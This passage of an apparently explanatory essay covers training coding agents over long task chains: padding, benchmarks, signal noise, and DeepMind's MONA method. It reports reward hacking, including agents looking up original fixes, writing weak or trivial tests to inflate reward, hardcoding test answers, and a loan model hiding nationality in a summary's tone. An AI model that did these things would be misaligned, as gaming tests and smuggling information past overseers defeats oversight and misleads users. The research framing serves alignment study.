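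The main results cover solved tasks and partial progress, not code size. The agent is also given all the requirements at the start, so it never has to adapt its own earlier code to an unexpected request. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents' programs deteriorated when they had to do this.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) uses larger tasks, in which the agent rebuilds a complete project from a specification, but the reward is still a single score at the end. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an episode can exceed the amount of text that a model can hold at once, so the agent has to rely on files and test results from earlier in its work. Each task is still one reported issue with one hidden check. All three recipes lengthen the episode, but none extends the reward beyond the end of the task.

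Tasks with a longer horizon already exist as benchmarks. *SWE-CI* (2026) derives each new requirement from the gap between the agent's current code and a target version, so the agent's earlier work affects what it has to do next. FeatureLoop, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), has 61 tasks in which a user keeps refining the same program while the checks for earlier requirements still apply. Using such a benchmark for training would mostly require many more tasks.

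Testing features in combination might be an easier substitute for a second task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) let agents see tests of each feature on its own but hid tests that use several features together. Hidden tests like these could expose some rigid designs, though they would not detect harmless padding.

### Would the code become clean?

On faul_sname's page, Schoen predicted that code would become very clean once models had to maintain it, but only for a time. After that, models would optimise for whatever design patterns suit many agents working together. Schoen wrote question marks in place of a description of that code. faul_sname replied that the problem would be solved sooner, as soon as good code became a bigger competitive advantage than benchmark scores.

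No experiment has tested the prediction directly, but the evidence on later tasks gives some idea of what to expect. In the earlier example with five later tasks, padding did more harm than good once it reduced performance on each by more than 1.2 percentage points. With twenty later tasks, that limit falls to 0.3 points.

Padding probably doesn't do that much damage. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, most of the harm came from code that was already failing its tests, and extra lines didn't clearly predict failure. If that holds generally, training on long chains of tasks could give a model almost no reward for writing less code.

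Patel and colleagues' results are more compatible with Schoen's prediction. In their study, agents did worse even on agent-written code that had passed its tests, and changed checks predicted some of the failures. A loss of even 2 points on each of five later tasks would outweigh the 6-point gain on the first. A longer horizon would then discourage defensive code that hides errors. But the penalty would depend on what the checks do, so a model could avoid it by replacing a harmful check with a harmless one of the same length.

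Training over a longer series of tasks, with tests as the only reward, could even encourage some kinds of excess code. If the code must keep passing old tests, as in FeatureLoop, copying a working function is still safer than editing it, and the duplication causes problems only when a later task requires the same change in both copies. A model that has learned what kinds of task tend to follow might also add options and layers of abstraction in advance. Some would turn out to be useful, and the rest would be over-engineering learned from the reward.

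Such a reward doesn't account for human readers either. If agents can work around five near-identical functions, the reward doesn't train the model to merge them. This may be what Schoen meant by the question marks.

### What a longer horizon costs

Delay is a serious problem for any signal from real use. At one new version of its model every five hours, Cursor could release more than 800 versions if it waited six months to see whether an edit caused trouble, and the result would describe a version it had long since replaced. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

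Chains of simulated tasks avoid the wait but add noise. Suppose short code passes each of six tasks 80% of the time, while padding raises the first pass rate to 86% and lowers the other five to 78%. Short code then passes slightly more tasks per chain on average, 4.80 compared with 4.76. Detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about 4,800 chains of each kind. Detecting padding's advantage on the first task alone would take about 310 attempts of each kind. Since each chain has six tasks, comparing full chains requires over 90 times as many task attempts. These figures assume that the six results are independent, but an early mistake can make several later tasks fail, which makes the total noisier.

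Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which decision caused the result. If a program fails its sixth task because of a function written in the first, GRPO discourages every token in the chain equally, including those in five good patches. *The Verification Horizon* lists this as an open problem for agents that build whole projects, where the outcome depends on a long series of decisions. Dependencies between separate sessions are harder still. According to ZenML, Cursor's team found that these dependencies make it difficult to use standard reinforcement learning to train a model to save notes for later sessions. Code left for a later task creates the same kind of dependency. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor named better use of longer-term training signals as future work.

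Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial solution for single long episodes. When the model makes a local mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the hint and, for that turn only, trains the model without the hint to behave more like the model with it. Cursor used the method for coding style as well as tool calls. It could presumably work for padding too, with a hint such as "this function already exists in another file". But someone has to know where the mistake is before writing the hint, which is hard when the failure appears five tasks later.

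Longer horizons also give a model more opportunities for reward hacking. Even on single tasks, the Qwen Team found that 28.6% of one model's attempts passed the tests while using shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Penalizing such behaviour during training cut this to 0.6%. In a chain of tasks, an agent can set up a hack in one step that raises its reward in another. For example, if the agent's own tests stay in the project and later count toward its reward, it gains by writing weak tests early.

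### Short optimization with a far-sighted reviewer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a training method to remove the incentive for hacks of this kind. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its total effect on all rewards from then on:

ordinary: maximize rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: maximize rᵢ + approvalᵢ

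Here rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i, and the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Training never credits a step with rewards from later steps. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding experiment in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. Because the first model was already good at such problems, the prompt told it to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

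With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs then earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the thorough tests. Both versions used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward could influence how the model wrote the tests.

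The reward for the program also included a penalty of 0.002 per character. A proper solution of 300 characters that passes every test gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If all the tests have the same answer, a 40-character program that always returns it gets 0.92. The length penalty thus added to the incentive to weaken the tests under ordinary reinforcement learning. Both versions had the penalty, so the experiment can't show how MONA affects length.

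MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the same experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A model trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

The approval must also be a forecast, made without observing the outcome. In another MONA experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. In one version, the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the hack that MONA was supposed to prevent came back. One option for lengthening the horizon,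 a reward based on a second agent's success with the finished code, has the same weakness.

Applied to code length, MONA would reward the model for passing the current tests and add a reviewer's forecast of how the patch will affect later work. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result. In the six-task example, a reviewer who correctly expects padding to lower the score by 2 points on each of five later tasks would subtract 0.10. The padded habit would then earn 0.76 and the short one 0.80, the same difference as over the full chain. With a consistent reviewer, detecting that difference would take about 700 single tasks per habit instead of 4,800 chains.

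In practice, this is close to faul_sname's suggestion of putting reviews into the reward, except that the reviewer predicts consequences instead of grading style. The result depends on the forecast. If the reviewer expects a loss of only half a point per task, the padded habit earns 0.835, which is the higher reward. If the reviewer favors volume, as the judges of web pages did, its forecast will encourage padding. A designer could check for this before training by adding dead code to patches that already pass their tests and seeing whether the reviewer rates them lower.
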